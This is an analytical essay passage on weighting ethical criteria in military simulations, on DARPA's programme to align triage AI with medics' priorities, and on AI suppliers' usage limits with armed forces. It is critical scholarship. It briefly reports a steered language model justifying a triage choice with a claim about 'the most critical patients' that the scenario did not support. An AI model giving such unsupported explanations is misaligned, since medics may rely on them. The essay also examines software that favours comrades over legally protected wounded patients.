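Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the raw value of option *i* on criterion *j*, such as 12 hours, and *p*ᵢⱼ is that option's share of the criterion's total. The number of options is *m*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The entropy *h*ⱼ measures how even the shares are. It is 1 if all options have the same share and 0 if one option has the entire total. The weight *w*ⱼ is the criterion's unevenness, 1 − *h*ⱼ, divided by the sum of 1 − *h*ₖ over all criteria *k*.

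The three plans' shares of risk are 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9, which are fairly even and have an entropy of about 0.966. Their shares of delay are 12/18, 5/18 and 1/18, with an entropy of about 0.716. Subtracting each entropy from 1 gives 0.034 and 0.284, so the weights are about 0.11 for risk and 0.89 for delay. Plan C now scores highest with 0.89, ahead of B with 0.62 and A with 0.11.

Entropy measures how much the options differ on a criterion, not how much the criterion matters. Risk gets a low weight only because 2, 3 and 4 are proportionally closer together than 12, 5 and 1, and the weight would be the same if the column listed crates of rations instead of civilians. With these weights, sparing one civilian from risk is worth about 40 minutes of delay, a trade-off no stakeholder agreed to.

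Even changing the point from which delay is measured can reverse the result. If planners count delay from the order instead of from the unit's departure, they might add 20 hours to every plan. The differences between the plans stay the same, but the plans' shares of the total delay become much more even. The entropy weight of risk then rises from 0.11 to 0.71, and plan A ranks first.

Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020), in *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making*, also question whether the method is rational and found too many zeros in the data can distort its results. This could be a problem for a criterion such as civilian deaths, which planners hope will often be zero.

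The method is based on the sensible idea that a criterion cannot help anyone choose between options that are equal on it. Swing weighting uses the same idea, but it also requires people to say how much a difference between the options matters.

### Three new methods and a synthetic test

Akay and colleagues acknowledge that standard entropy weights do not necessarily reflect importance. Because a simulation tests each course of action in many situations, they can instead derive the weights from the variance, which is how much the scores change from one situation to another. They rank the courses of action by their average scores.

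They assume that a criterion should count for less if its variance is similar for every course of action. For example, they say casualties should get less weight if they remain high in all military scenarios. This is reasonable for choosing between the scenarios, but a commander who faces heavy casualties in every scenario may want to reject them all.

Akay and colleagues tested three methods on their hypothetical weapon that detects hostile vehicles. A light armoured formation approaches a friendly patrol, and the weapon's sensors detect no civilians. They aimed to rank two scenarios by how favourable it would be to use the weapon in each. Scenario 1 emphasises protecting the force, and scenario 2 is more ethically complex. They approximated a full simulation with 1,200 random samples.

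| Criterion | Scenario 1: average score (variance) | Scenario 2: average score (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Force protection | 15 (7) | 8 (2.5) |
| Proportionality | 4 (1) | 10 (4) |

The three methods gave different weights and did not agree on the ranking.

| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Total for scenario 1 | Total for scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information contents | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
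| Information gain with a human forecast | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Information gain from data alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The "information contents" method calculates each scenario's share of a criterion's variance and then the entropy of these shares. A criterion's weight is its entropy divided by the total entropy of all criteria. But entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so the method gives the most weight to the criterion whose variance is most similar across the scenarios, which is the opposite of what the premise requires.

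The standard method avoids the problem by subtracting entropy from 1. Doing the same here would give force protection a weight of 0.38 and proportionality 0.62, and would rank scenario 2 first instead of scenario 1. The mistake may come from the paper's description of standard entropy weighting, which wrongly states that more variable criteria get lower weights.

In the version with a human forecast, an expert predicts how each criterion's variance will divide between the scenarios. The method compares the predicted shares *q* with the simulated shares *p* using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is zero if they match and grows as they differ more. The forecast for force protection was close (0.7 and 0.3, against 0.74 and 0.26 in the simulation). The one for proportionality was further off (0.1 and 0.9, against 0.2 and 0.8), so proportionality received 93% of the weight.

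This method gives a criterion more weight when the expert predicts it less accurately. If the expert had predicted proportionality perfectly, its weight would have been zero and the ranking would have depended on force protection alone. Akay and colleagues describe the forecast as the decision-maker's belief about importance, but the expert never says whether proportionality matters more than force protection.

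The version that uses data alone always gives equal weights. It takes each criterion's entropy and subtracts the sum of 1 − entropy for all the other criteria. With *R* criteria, the result is the total entropy minus (*R* − 1), which is the same for every criterion. The paper's text instead describes taking the gap between a criterion's entropy and the average entropy of the others, but these gaps add up to zero, so they cannot be scaled to add up to 1.

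Akay and colleagues anticipate the objection that none of this measures importance. They reply that the decision-maker has approved the measures, and that the range of each measure should reflect how much it matters. A commander could, for example, make proportionality count four times as much by giving it a scale four times as long. But that amounts to stating weights in advance, and the software would multiply the commander's weights by its own. If the expert's forecast for proportionality were perfect, the software's weight for it would be zero, and the commander's factor of four would have no effect.

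The methods therefore still have the basic problem with entropy weighting. The test shows that the choice of formula can reverse a ranking, and Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement is important. They did not ask any commanders or other stakeholders whether they agreed with the weights.

### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning roughly that they can't be compared on a common scale. Martijn Boot argues that, in many cases, this prevents anyone from assigning determinate weights to competing values. If he is right, better formulas or better consultation would not produce the right weights in those cases, because there would be no right weights to find.

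The best-known argument for incommensurability is based on small improvements. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Therefore, neither career is better than the other, and they are not equally good.

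The same could be true of plans A and C. A commander might think neither is better, and still think so if plan C became ten minutes faster. A weighted sum cannot express this judgement, because one total is always higher unless the two are equal.

Philosophers disagree about what such examples prove. Some think that one option is better but that people lack the knowledge to see which. Others think that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", with borderline cases. Ruth Chang argues that the options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". All of these views allow for cases in which nobody can defend an exact weight, so a designer can face this difficulty whichever view is right.

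Some trade-offs may also be objectionable in themselves. Raz considers someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would find the offer insulting, and Raz thinks that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what it means to have such a relationship. Van de Poel similarly suggests that, in design, some moral values impose obligations that people must meet to a minimum extent, and that trade-offs may be acceptable only above that minimum.

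Van de Poel also applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to conflicts between values. If each criterion gives only a ranking of three or more options, no general procedure can combine the rankings without breaking at least one of several reasonable conditions. One condition, which the Borda count breaks, is that the order of two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Weighted sums avoid this problem by assuming that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another at a known rate. Anyone who thinks the values are incommensurable would reject that assumption.

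Commanders have to choose between plans, and their choices imply an exchange rate. Choosing plan A over plan B, for example, means accepting seven more hours of delay to spare one civilian from risk. But the choice does not show that the rate was correct or that the commander would apply it again. The law also requires commanders to compare civilian harm with military advantage when deciding whether an attack is proportionate, but it provides no exchange rate.

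Sometimes more information makes the comparison easier. A delay matters because of its effects, so planners should ask what those would be. If wounded soldiers are waiting at the outpost, the choice is partly between risks to different people's lives, which is easier to discuss than a choice between lives and hours. The choice is still hard because people may disagree about how much risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians.

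Doing without weights can also lead to worse plans, especially in a simulation with thousands of choices. Suppose the software may replace a plan with any other that is not clearly worse. It could replace plan A with plan C, and later replace C with a plan that puts three civilians at risk and takes 13 hours. Each replacement seems acceptable, but the final plan is riskier and slower than A. Fixed weights would prevent this, as would comparing each new plan with all the earlier ones.

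### Legal limits, clear losers and a range of weights

Planners can make much of the decision before they need any weights, starting by removing every plan that breaks the law, however well it scores otherwise. Akay and colleagues partly do this, since their weapon may act only if it can reliably distinguish targets from non-targets. But they treat proportionality as a score that force protection can outweigh. In two of their three rankings, scenario 1 ranks first despite scoring much lower on proportionality. A disproportionate attack is illegal, so no amount of force protection should compensate for it.

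*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a benchmark for language models in simulated military decisions, measures whether models follow the legal rules on targeting separately from how much civilian harm they tolerate. Proportionality is hard to turn into a fixed limit, though, because the acceptable harm depends on the military advantage. A simulation could remove clear violations automatically and leave doubtful cases for a lawyer to examine before the commander sees them.

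A limit can also exclude a good option if it applies to the wrong thing. Van de Poel describes the search for a new refrigerant after governments banned CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Engineers set limits on toxicity, flammability and the time the gas stays in the atmosphere, and only one of the candidates he lists met them all. Environmental groups objected that this one would contribute too much to global warming. Greenpeace persuaded a refrigerator maker in the former East Germany to use a flammable coolant instead, and the product passed its safety inspection because the refrigerator as a whole had a low risk of explosion. Similarly, a simulation should limit the harm a plan does rather than features usually associated with harm.

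Next, planners can remove any plan that is no better than another on any criterion and worse on at least one. A plan D with three civilians at risk and a delay of six hours would drop out, because plan B puts the same number at risk and is an hour faster. This step needs no weights, even if the criteria are incommensurable, because it compares civilians only with civilians and hours only with hours. But it considers only measured criteria. Plan D might have an unmeasured advantage, such as avoiding a road that ambulances need, so planners should be able to see which plans the software removed and why.

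If several plans remain, the software can report how their ranking depends on the weights. The British guidance calls for this sensitivity analysis and gives an example in which raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60%, with smaller cuts to two others, reverses the order of the top two options. The guidance is for public spending, but the same calculation works for the three plans.

| Weight of civilian risk | Best plan | Delay worth accepting to spare one civilian from risk |
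|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 | C | Less than 4 hours |
| 0.42 to 0.56 | B | 4 to 7 hours |
| Above 0.56 | A | More than 7 hours |

The last column puts the choice in terms that a commander, a lawyer or a civilian representative can discuss. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off the same way, as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. Stakeholders do not have to agree on an exact weight. If one group wants a weight of 0.6 for risk and another wants 0.9, plan A wins either way. But if their weights range from 0.3 to 0.7, any of the three plans could win, and the commander should know that the choice depends on a disagreement about values.

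The same analysis would have made the synthetic test more informative. Scenario 1 ranks first when force protection's weight is above about 0.46, and scenario 2 ranks first below that. The information contents method gave force protection a weight of 0.54, so a fairly small change in the weights would have put scenario 2 first.

Planners should also vary the estimates, because an error of one person can affect the choice more than a disagreement about values. If plan A actually puts three civilians at risk instead of two, it is no safer than plan B and takes seven hours longer, so plan B is better whatever the weights.

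This takes more computing than a single ranking, and someone still has to decide which range of weights is reasonable. An autonomous weapon that calculated its own weights would have no commander to read the table, so its designers would have to decide in advance what it should do when the ranking depends on the weights.

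## Matching AI triage decisions to the priorities of medics

Akay and colleagues' methods calculate weights for ethical criteria without asking anyone what matters to them. Researchers on In the Moment, a programme that the US agency DARPA announced in March 2022, instead measure how an expert decides hard cases, then adjust an AI system to decide the same way. Most of their work concerns triage, or choosing whom to treat first when there are too few medics or supplies for everyone.

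DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), defines difficult decisions as those on which trusted people often disagree and no right answer exists, and which involve uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values. Developers usually test an AI system against known right answers. Because these decisions have none, DARPA instead judges a system by how closely it resembles a trusted human. The eventual aim is "human-off-the-loop" software, which would make such decisions without a person checking each one.

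DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) proposes evaluating AI triage decisions with a method from medical imaging. Radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so evaluators check whether a program's line falls within the spread of the experts' lines. The comparison is imperfect because an organ has a real edge, even if nobody can see it clearly, while medics who disagree about whether to treat an attacker before a victim aren't making small errors around a hidden correct answer. And if all the experts share a bias, software with the same bias would pass the test.

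### From hard choices to a profile

The researchers first give medics "probes", which are questions about hard choices. Each probe is designed to reveal a particular attribute, a measured tendency in how a person decides. McVay, de Visser and colleagues used four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The choices in the last column are illustrative.

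| Attribute | What it measures | A choice that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treat the attacker or the victim |
| Affiliation focus | How far a medic ranks patients by their connection to the medic's own unit | Treat a comrade or a stranger with similar wounds |
| Personal safety | How far a medic puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous | Cross open ground to reach a patient or wait behind cover |
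| Search or stay | How far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the present ones | Leave a patient to check the next building or stay |

Some of these tendencies used to have less neutral names. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the programme, listed fairness as an attribute and gave favouring one's own group as an example of unfairness. A similar tendency is now called high affiliation focus. The new name is better for a measurement because it doesn't imply that the tendency is right or wrong, but it also makes a questionable preference look like just another setting.

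The medic's answers then become a numerical profile, which in its simplest form is one number per attribute, from 0 to 1. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, prefer a probability distribution, because an average doesn't show how consistent a person is. A medic who always chooses a middling option and one who alternates between extremes could both average 0.5. To get a smooth distribution from a few answers, the researchers use kernel density estimation, which places a small hump at each answer and adds the humps together.

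An alignment score compares the medic's distribution *P* with the distribution *Q* of the AI system's choices. Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2:

JSD = ½ *D*(*P*, *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*, *M*)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Akay and colleagues used to compare a forecast with simulated results. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all.

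Suppose a medic's choices show low affiliation focus in 10% of cases, medium in 30% and high in 60%. An AI system with shares of 20%, 30% and 50% has a divergence of about 0.02 from the medic. A system with the opposite pattern, 60%, 30% and 10%, has a divergence of about 0.29. If the alignment score is 1 minus the divergence, the two systems score 0.98 and 0.71. Anyone who sets a minimum score for fielding a system would need to know that one with the reverse of the medic's priorities can still score 0.71.

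Finally, the researchers test whether people would delegate by showing medics the decisions of several decision-makers and asking how much they trust each one and which they would let decide for them. DARPA uses "trust" to mean a person's willingness to hand over a difficult decision.

### Steering a language model

Hu and colleagues' first method was to describe the desired attribute in the model's instructions, for example by defining high or low fairness. They also sampled several answers under the opposite instruction and counted each as a vote against the option it chose. Their best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, chose the intended option in 83% of cases when the target was a high level of an attribute and 86% when it was a low level. But the test had only 62 scenarios and targeted one attribute at a time, and the cognitive scientists who wrote the scenarios made it obvious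 which option matched which attribute.

The models also generated explanations for their choices, which need checking because a medic in a real emergency might believe an unsupported one. In one scenario, six casualties arrive with only an inexperienced soldier to help. The model, set to avoid risk, chose to treat three patients itself and leave three to the soldier. Its explanation was that this let it focus on "the most critical patients", although the scenario did not specify who was most critical.

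Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, separated scoring the options from choosing between them. For each attribute, a language model receives a definition and five similar cases that people have already scored, then writes a short reason and scores all the options together. An ordinary formula then selects the option whose scores are closest to the medic's profile. The distance is √Σⱼ(*s*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)², where *s*ⱼ is an option's score on attribute *j* and *t*ⱼ is the medic's target.

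In this invented example, two soldiers have similar wounds. One medic has a merit focus of 0.8 and an affiliation focus of 0.7, while another has a merit focus of 0.2 and an affiliation focus of 0.8.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from first medic | Distance from second medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a comrade who was hurt after ignoring a warning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
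| Treat a stranger who was hurt while rescuing others | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The system would treat the stranger first on behalf of the first medic and the comrade first on behalf of the second. It can reuse the same scores for any number of medics, because only the last calculation changes. Anyone reviewing the decision can also see which scores produced it.

The formula contains value judgements of its own. It gives every attribute the same weight, and if affiliation counted three times as much, the first medic's system would choose the comrade too. Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work. The formula also uses only the attributes in the profile. If the stranger were bleeding to death and the comrade had a broken finger, the distances would not change unless the designers had added medical urgency as an attribute or dealt with it beforehand.

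A single number can also exaggerate a tendency. Suppose a medic favours comrades in 60% of cases and so has an affiliation focus of 0.6. If every choice is between an option that scores 1 and another that scores 0, the first is always nearer to 0.6, so the system would favour comrades every time. Cohn and colleagues' distributions could prevent this if the system reproduces the whole distribution instead of picking the nearest option.

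Adams and colleagues tested their method on two sets of chatbot answers, one labelled for moral values such as care and loyalty and the other for qualities such as helpfulness. With small models, the method found the best-matching answer in 55% to 56% of cases across all profiles, only slightly better than chance. A model with 70 billion parameters, tested on a sample of profiles, reached 59% on moral values and 68% on the other set. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably do better. In triage, McVay and colleagues found that steered models matched their targets significantly better than unsteered ones on all four attributes, and on real participants' profiles combining all four.

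### What military medical staff trusted

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, most of them combat medics, and report results for up to 64. The researchers measured each participant's attributes and selected the AI profiles that matched them most and least closely. Participants then saw triage decisions from an aligned system, a misaligned one and an unsteered baseline, and rated their trust in each.

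Greater alignment correlated with greater trust, at 0.22 when the systems differed on a single attribute (189 ratings from 63 people) and 0.23 when they differed on several (256 ratings from 64 people). Neither result is likely to be due to chance. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

A correlation of 0.22 is small. Its square is about 0.05, so alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The rest presumably depends in part on how readily each person trusts anyone and whether the decisions looked medically sound. The link may be even weaker in practice, because the researchers deliberately included the worst-matching profiles, and the systems a medic might really be offered would probably be more alike.

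The 5% and the 85% can both be true. Suppose four medics rate their trust in the baseline at 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and each trusts the aligned system half a point more. All four would choose the aligned system, yet the correlation between the type of system and trust would be only 0.22, because trust varies much more between medics than between systems. A forced choice removes the differences between medics but doesn't show how small the preference is.

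The 85% also matches a target. Kitware, one of the companies that built the systems, writes in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the programme's second phase aimed to raise the preference for aligned systems over baselines from 60% to 85%. Its later article, *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), presents these figures as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. The study doesn't support this much stronger claim. Participants chose between two AI systems, so a medic who would never let software decide could still prefer the aligned one. DARPA's original plan included a human triage professional for comparison, which would have helped to show whether medics would delegate decisions to AI, but the design that McVay and colleagues describe compares only AI systems.

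Earlier experiments in the programme had weaker results. Cohn and colleagues first measured how much 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics prioritised the number of lives saved and patients' later quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The team had asked only about 12 questions per attribute, but its analysis suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50. After the team simplified the scenarios and added injury scores, alignment predicted trust for the number of lives saved but not for quality of life. When the team rescored the same data using a new method it had developed, alignment predicted trust for both.

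Revising a method after a failure is normal in early research, but researchers who devise a scoring method after seeing a weak result need to test it on new data. McVay and colleagues' study is more convincing partly because it found the link with different attributes. The journal article *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (October 2025) has the same conclusion in its title.

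A related pilot suggests that the effect isn't limited to professionals. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians without medical training. When the AI made the same choice as a participant, the odds of a higher trust rating rose by 87%. Explanations made the most difference to people who already agreed with the AI, which is a little worrying because people with mistaken views need good explanations most.

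### Virtual reality and the British trials

A medic's answers on a screen may not predict what they do among casualties. McVay and colleagues therefore also put people in a virtual-reality scene where they could move about and treat patients more freely. The attribute scores predicted several kinds of behaviour, including the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and reactions to a threat. The researchers' summary gives no effect sizes, so it's unclear how well the scores predicted any of these. The exercise also tests only the profile, not the software steered to match it, which could make poor decisions even if the profile described the medic perfectly.

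British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. 16 Medical Regiment was one of the units involved, according to ParaData, a history site for Britain's airborne forces. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the procedure but gives no results. The medics made decisions in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Next, they reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" and decided whether they would delegate to it. The "lead medic" was an AI system that either matched or contradicted their priorities, but the organisers told them only afterwards that it was AI.

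The British list of attributes kept merit focus and affiliation focus but dropped personal safety and search or stay. It added quality of life and quantity of life, the two attributes from Cohn and colleagues' experiments. Any difference between the British and American results may come from the change in attributes, the participants or the scenarios.

DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, written for companies applying to do related research in 2025, states that there is no canonical set of attributes and adds, "We need to understand what to align to." DARPA's *SBIR*, the call for that research, still treated it as a hypothesis that such attributes can be measured and are linked to people's decisions. This was an honest position two years into the programme, but it means that researchers must still use their own judgement to choose the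 attributes. Patients might have suggested others, such as whether a medic asks for consent or relieves pain.

Hiding the AI lets participants judge the decisions without being influenced by their opinion of machines. But a medic in a real emergency would know who or what was deciding, and Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and the military. The trials can show whether similarity makes a stranger's decisions more trustworthy, but not how many medics would delegate to something they knew to be software.

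### Priorities for a computer network

The programme's second phase extended the approach to cyber defence, where the attributes are confidentiality, integrity and availability. A compromised server may leak data if it stays online, but restoring it interrupts the service. An operator at a hospital might want to keep the service running, while one at an intelligence agency might prefer an hour's outage to the risk of a leak.

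Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, steer a trained defence program without retraining it. The program assigns a probability to each possible action, and a second set of probabilities favours the operator's priority. The system mixes the two:

π = (1 − α) π(trained) + α π(aligned)

Suppose the trained program would leave a server online with probability 0.7 and restore it with probability 0.3, while the probabilities that favour confidentiality are 0.1 and 0.9. With α at 0.5, the system restores the server with probability 0.6. The adaptive version changes α during an attack, based on what the program can observe of the network.

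In simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines, this method improved alignment while preserving the core defence performance. The alternative of building the priorities into training stopped working in the larger networks. Small gains in alignment also reduced ordinary performance more when alignment was already high.

Mujtaba and colleagues, however, measure alignment by how much damage the program prevents on the servers that matter for each attribute, not by how closely it resembles a particular operator. This is closer to ordinary engineering, because whether a confidential database has leaked is a matter of fact. It also avoids the main moral problem with the triage work, since nobody has to rank one patient above another.

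### Why trust does not settle the priorities

A study of trust can establish whose decisions a medic will accept, but not whether the priorities behind those decisions are right. Suppose a medic strongly favours members of their own unit. A system that does the same would get a high alignment score, and the medic would probably trust it more than a fairer one, so the experiment would count as a success.

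Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust". Shared priorities are not enough for that. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person would also consider how accurate an AI system's beliefs are and what actions it can take. A system may share a medic's priorities exactly and still miss internal bleeding. Alignment could do harm if it makes the medic less likely to check the system's decisions. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) reports that people tend to trust AI too much in grave decisions and argues that an aligned system should sometimes counteract this, whereas developers who aim to increase delegation have the opposite goal.

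The studies also did not ask patients, who are decision subjects in the terms of the British toolkit. Researchers measured the priorities of medical staff and people playing that role, and asked them whom they trusted. A wounded soldier may well accept that a medic treats the most urgent case first, but is unlikely to agree to wait because the software has copied a stranger's loyalty to another unit. Patients can't answer questions during an emergency, but former patients, soldiers and civilians could discuss the priorities beforehand, as the Australian survey's participants did with drones.

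Patients already depend on the priorities of whichever medic finds them. But a medic's partiality affects only the patients that medic can reach, while software can apply the same partiality in many places at once. The software's partiality is also a design decision, for which someone is responsible. Cohn and colleagues themselves warn that a system aligned with a medic who cares strongly about quality of life might give lower priority to patients with severe disabilities.

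A profile may not represent what the medic believes, because it records what they tend to choose under pressure, which may include habits they would be ashamed of. Manders-Huits saw this gap between preferences and values in value sensitive design. Researchers could narrow it by showing medics their profiles and asking which parts they want an AI system to copy, since a medic with an affiliation focus of 0.8 might well want the system's set to 0.

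Personal safety is a further problem because the software itself is not at risk. When it directs a medic on the ground, its setting for personal safety determines how much danger the medic faces. A system aligned with a bold commander could send a cautious medic across open ground, so the medic should have some say in the setting.

### The case for adjustable alignment

According to DARPA, Turek, then the programme's manager, rejected giving every system the same "one-size-fits-all risk values" because combat changes quickly and a commander's intentions differ from one situation to the next. For example, a medic with one patient and a helicopter overhead can do things that would lead to deaths after a bombing with 50 casualties.

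Adams and colleagues add that the usual training of language models reflects people's preferences only on average. The average may suit nobody in particular and can obscure minority views. They also found that unsteered models leaned towards options that scored high on moral values and other attributes, so leaving a model unsteered does not make it neutral. A defence ministry that declines to choose priorities would therefore accept those of the company that trained the model, probably without knowing what they are. An adjustable system at least makes the priorities visible, so people can object to them.

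This is a strong case for making priorities explicit and adjustable, but a weaker one for copying them from an individual. If the right priorities depend on the mission, the commander or the medical service could set them for each mission, after consulting medics and possible patients. The same rules would then apply to every patient in the same place, whichever medic's device was used. The remaining argument for personal profiles is that people delegate more readily to a system that resembles them. With a correlation of 0.22, that benefit seems too small to justify treating similar patients differently.

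Personal matching might be more defensible where the medic still makes the decisions. A system matched to a medic could point out a choice that departs from the medic's habits, or show what a colleague with other priorities would do. McVay and colleagues suggest research on whether such software could help people understand the trade-offs between courses of action. The medic would then use disagreement to improve a decision, instead of removing the disagreement by delegating to a matched system.

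### What the law decides before any profile applies

For wounded soldiers, the law already settles some of the questions that the programme treats as having no right answer. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 provides that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The article also protects the enemy's wounded and forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality and similar criteria. The First Additional Protocol, which Britain has ratified and the United States has not, extends the principle to wounded civilians.

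Affiliation focus conflicts with this rule, because belonging to the medic's unit is not a medical reason. Merit focus conflicts with it too. *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on software for comparing steered models, gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are more serious. The baseline model treats the thief first. The model steered towards moral desert, an earlier name for an attribute similar to merit focus, treats the other person first because of their greater "moral merit". The paper presents this as successful steering, but a military medic who made a wounded enemy wait for this reason would be breaking the rule.

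Defenders of affiliation focus could answer that it matters only when injuries are about equal, which is how Dstl describes the British test. Some military ethicists go further and argue that doctors may sometimes put their own side's soldiers first because they have special duties to them. Equal injuries are the harder case, since something other than urgency has to break the tie. But read literally, the article excludes unit membership even then, and drawing lots or treating the nearer casualty first would break the tie without favouring anyone. Comparable injuries are also rarely identical in practice, so a system designed to favour comrades in ties may classify too many cases as ties.

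Studying these tendencies is still worthwhile, because an army can't correct a bias it hasn't measured. But triage software shouldn't be designed to match them. If affiliation focus predicts whom a medic treats first, that is a reason to improve training and to keep the same bias out of the software.

Legal limits would have to come first, as with plans in a simulation. The system would rank patients by medical urgency, remove every option that departs from that order for any other reason, and only then apply a profile to the remaining options. Cohn and colleagues similarly recommend that personal profiles should complement military doctrine and not override it.

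Suppose a comrade has a broken arm, and another comrade and an enemy soldier are both bleeding heavily. Under this procedure, the comrade with the broken arm waits, whatever the medic's profile. Between the two who are bleeding, the system looks for a medical difference, such as who is losing blood faster, and ignores which side they are on. Once both are stable, the profile could help decide whether the medic should search the next building or stay. The law gives no exact answer, and experienced medics may reasonably differ.

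Much would remain adjustable, because "urgent medical reasons" does not settle whether a medic should first treat the most badly injured patient or several others who are more likely to survive. These adjustments would still need limits, for example to stop a preference for later quality of life from becoming discrimination against disabled patients.

Deleting affiliation from the profile would not guarantee that the system ignores it, because the language model may have its own bias. Testers could run each case twice, changing only the patients' uniforms, and require the order of treatment to stay the same. This would turn the legal rule into a testable design requirement. The test would also have to cover less obvious clues to affiliation, such as a patient's language or the side of the road where the medic found them. A similar test for merit could swap the injuries of the attacker and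 the victim.

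## Disputes between AI suppliers and armed forces over permitted uses

A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to an armed force can't foresee every use the buyer will make of it, but it can attach a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do with the model. In a values hierarchy, each item on that list would be a norm. The company and the customer negotiate these norms in a contract, and if they fail to agree, a government or a court may step in.

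### Google and Project Maven

In 2017, the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google was one of its suppliers. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Google replied that its software was for non-offensive uses, but the employees feared it could help select people for attack. About a dozen employees resigned.

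In June 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In February 2025, it removed these exclusions. It now commits to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which leaves far more to judgement than the exclusions did.

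Employees rarely have this much influence. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) draws on a review of 17 publications and workshops with 19 AI practitioners to examine what happens when employees' values clash with their company's. Most of the publications implied that companies adopt ethical practices because they are profitable or because regulators require them. In one earlier study the paper discusses, practitioners asked first whether an action was legal, and many put ethics second. People who think this way would probably not object to a contract that allowed every lawful use.

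Ryan and colleagues recommend ethics review committees, ombudsmen, outside audits and independent organisations for whistle-blowers. These would give employees an alternative to resigning or going to the press. But the company could still overrule a committee it appoints, just as Google could withdraw its own principles.

### The two limits Anthropic wanted to keep

In the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, the company's management insisted on limits. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy, relaxed for this work, allowed offensive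 cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare".

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

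Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The limit on weapons was mainly about reliability. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the company accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. It opposed mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, so a more accurate model would not remove that objection.

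According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If all mass surveillance is illegal, a clause permitting only lawful uses already excludes it, and Anthropic's limit on such surveillance would not have restricted the Pentagon further.

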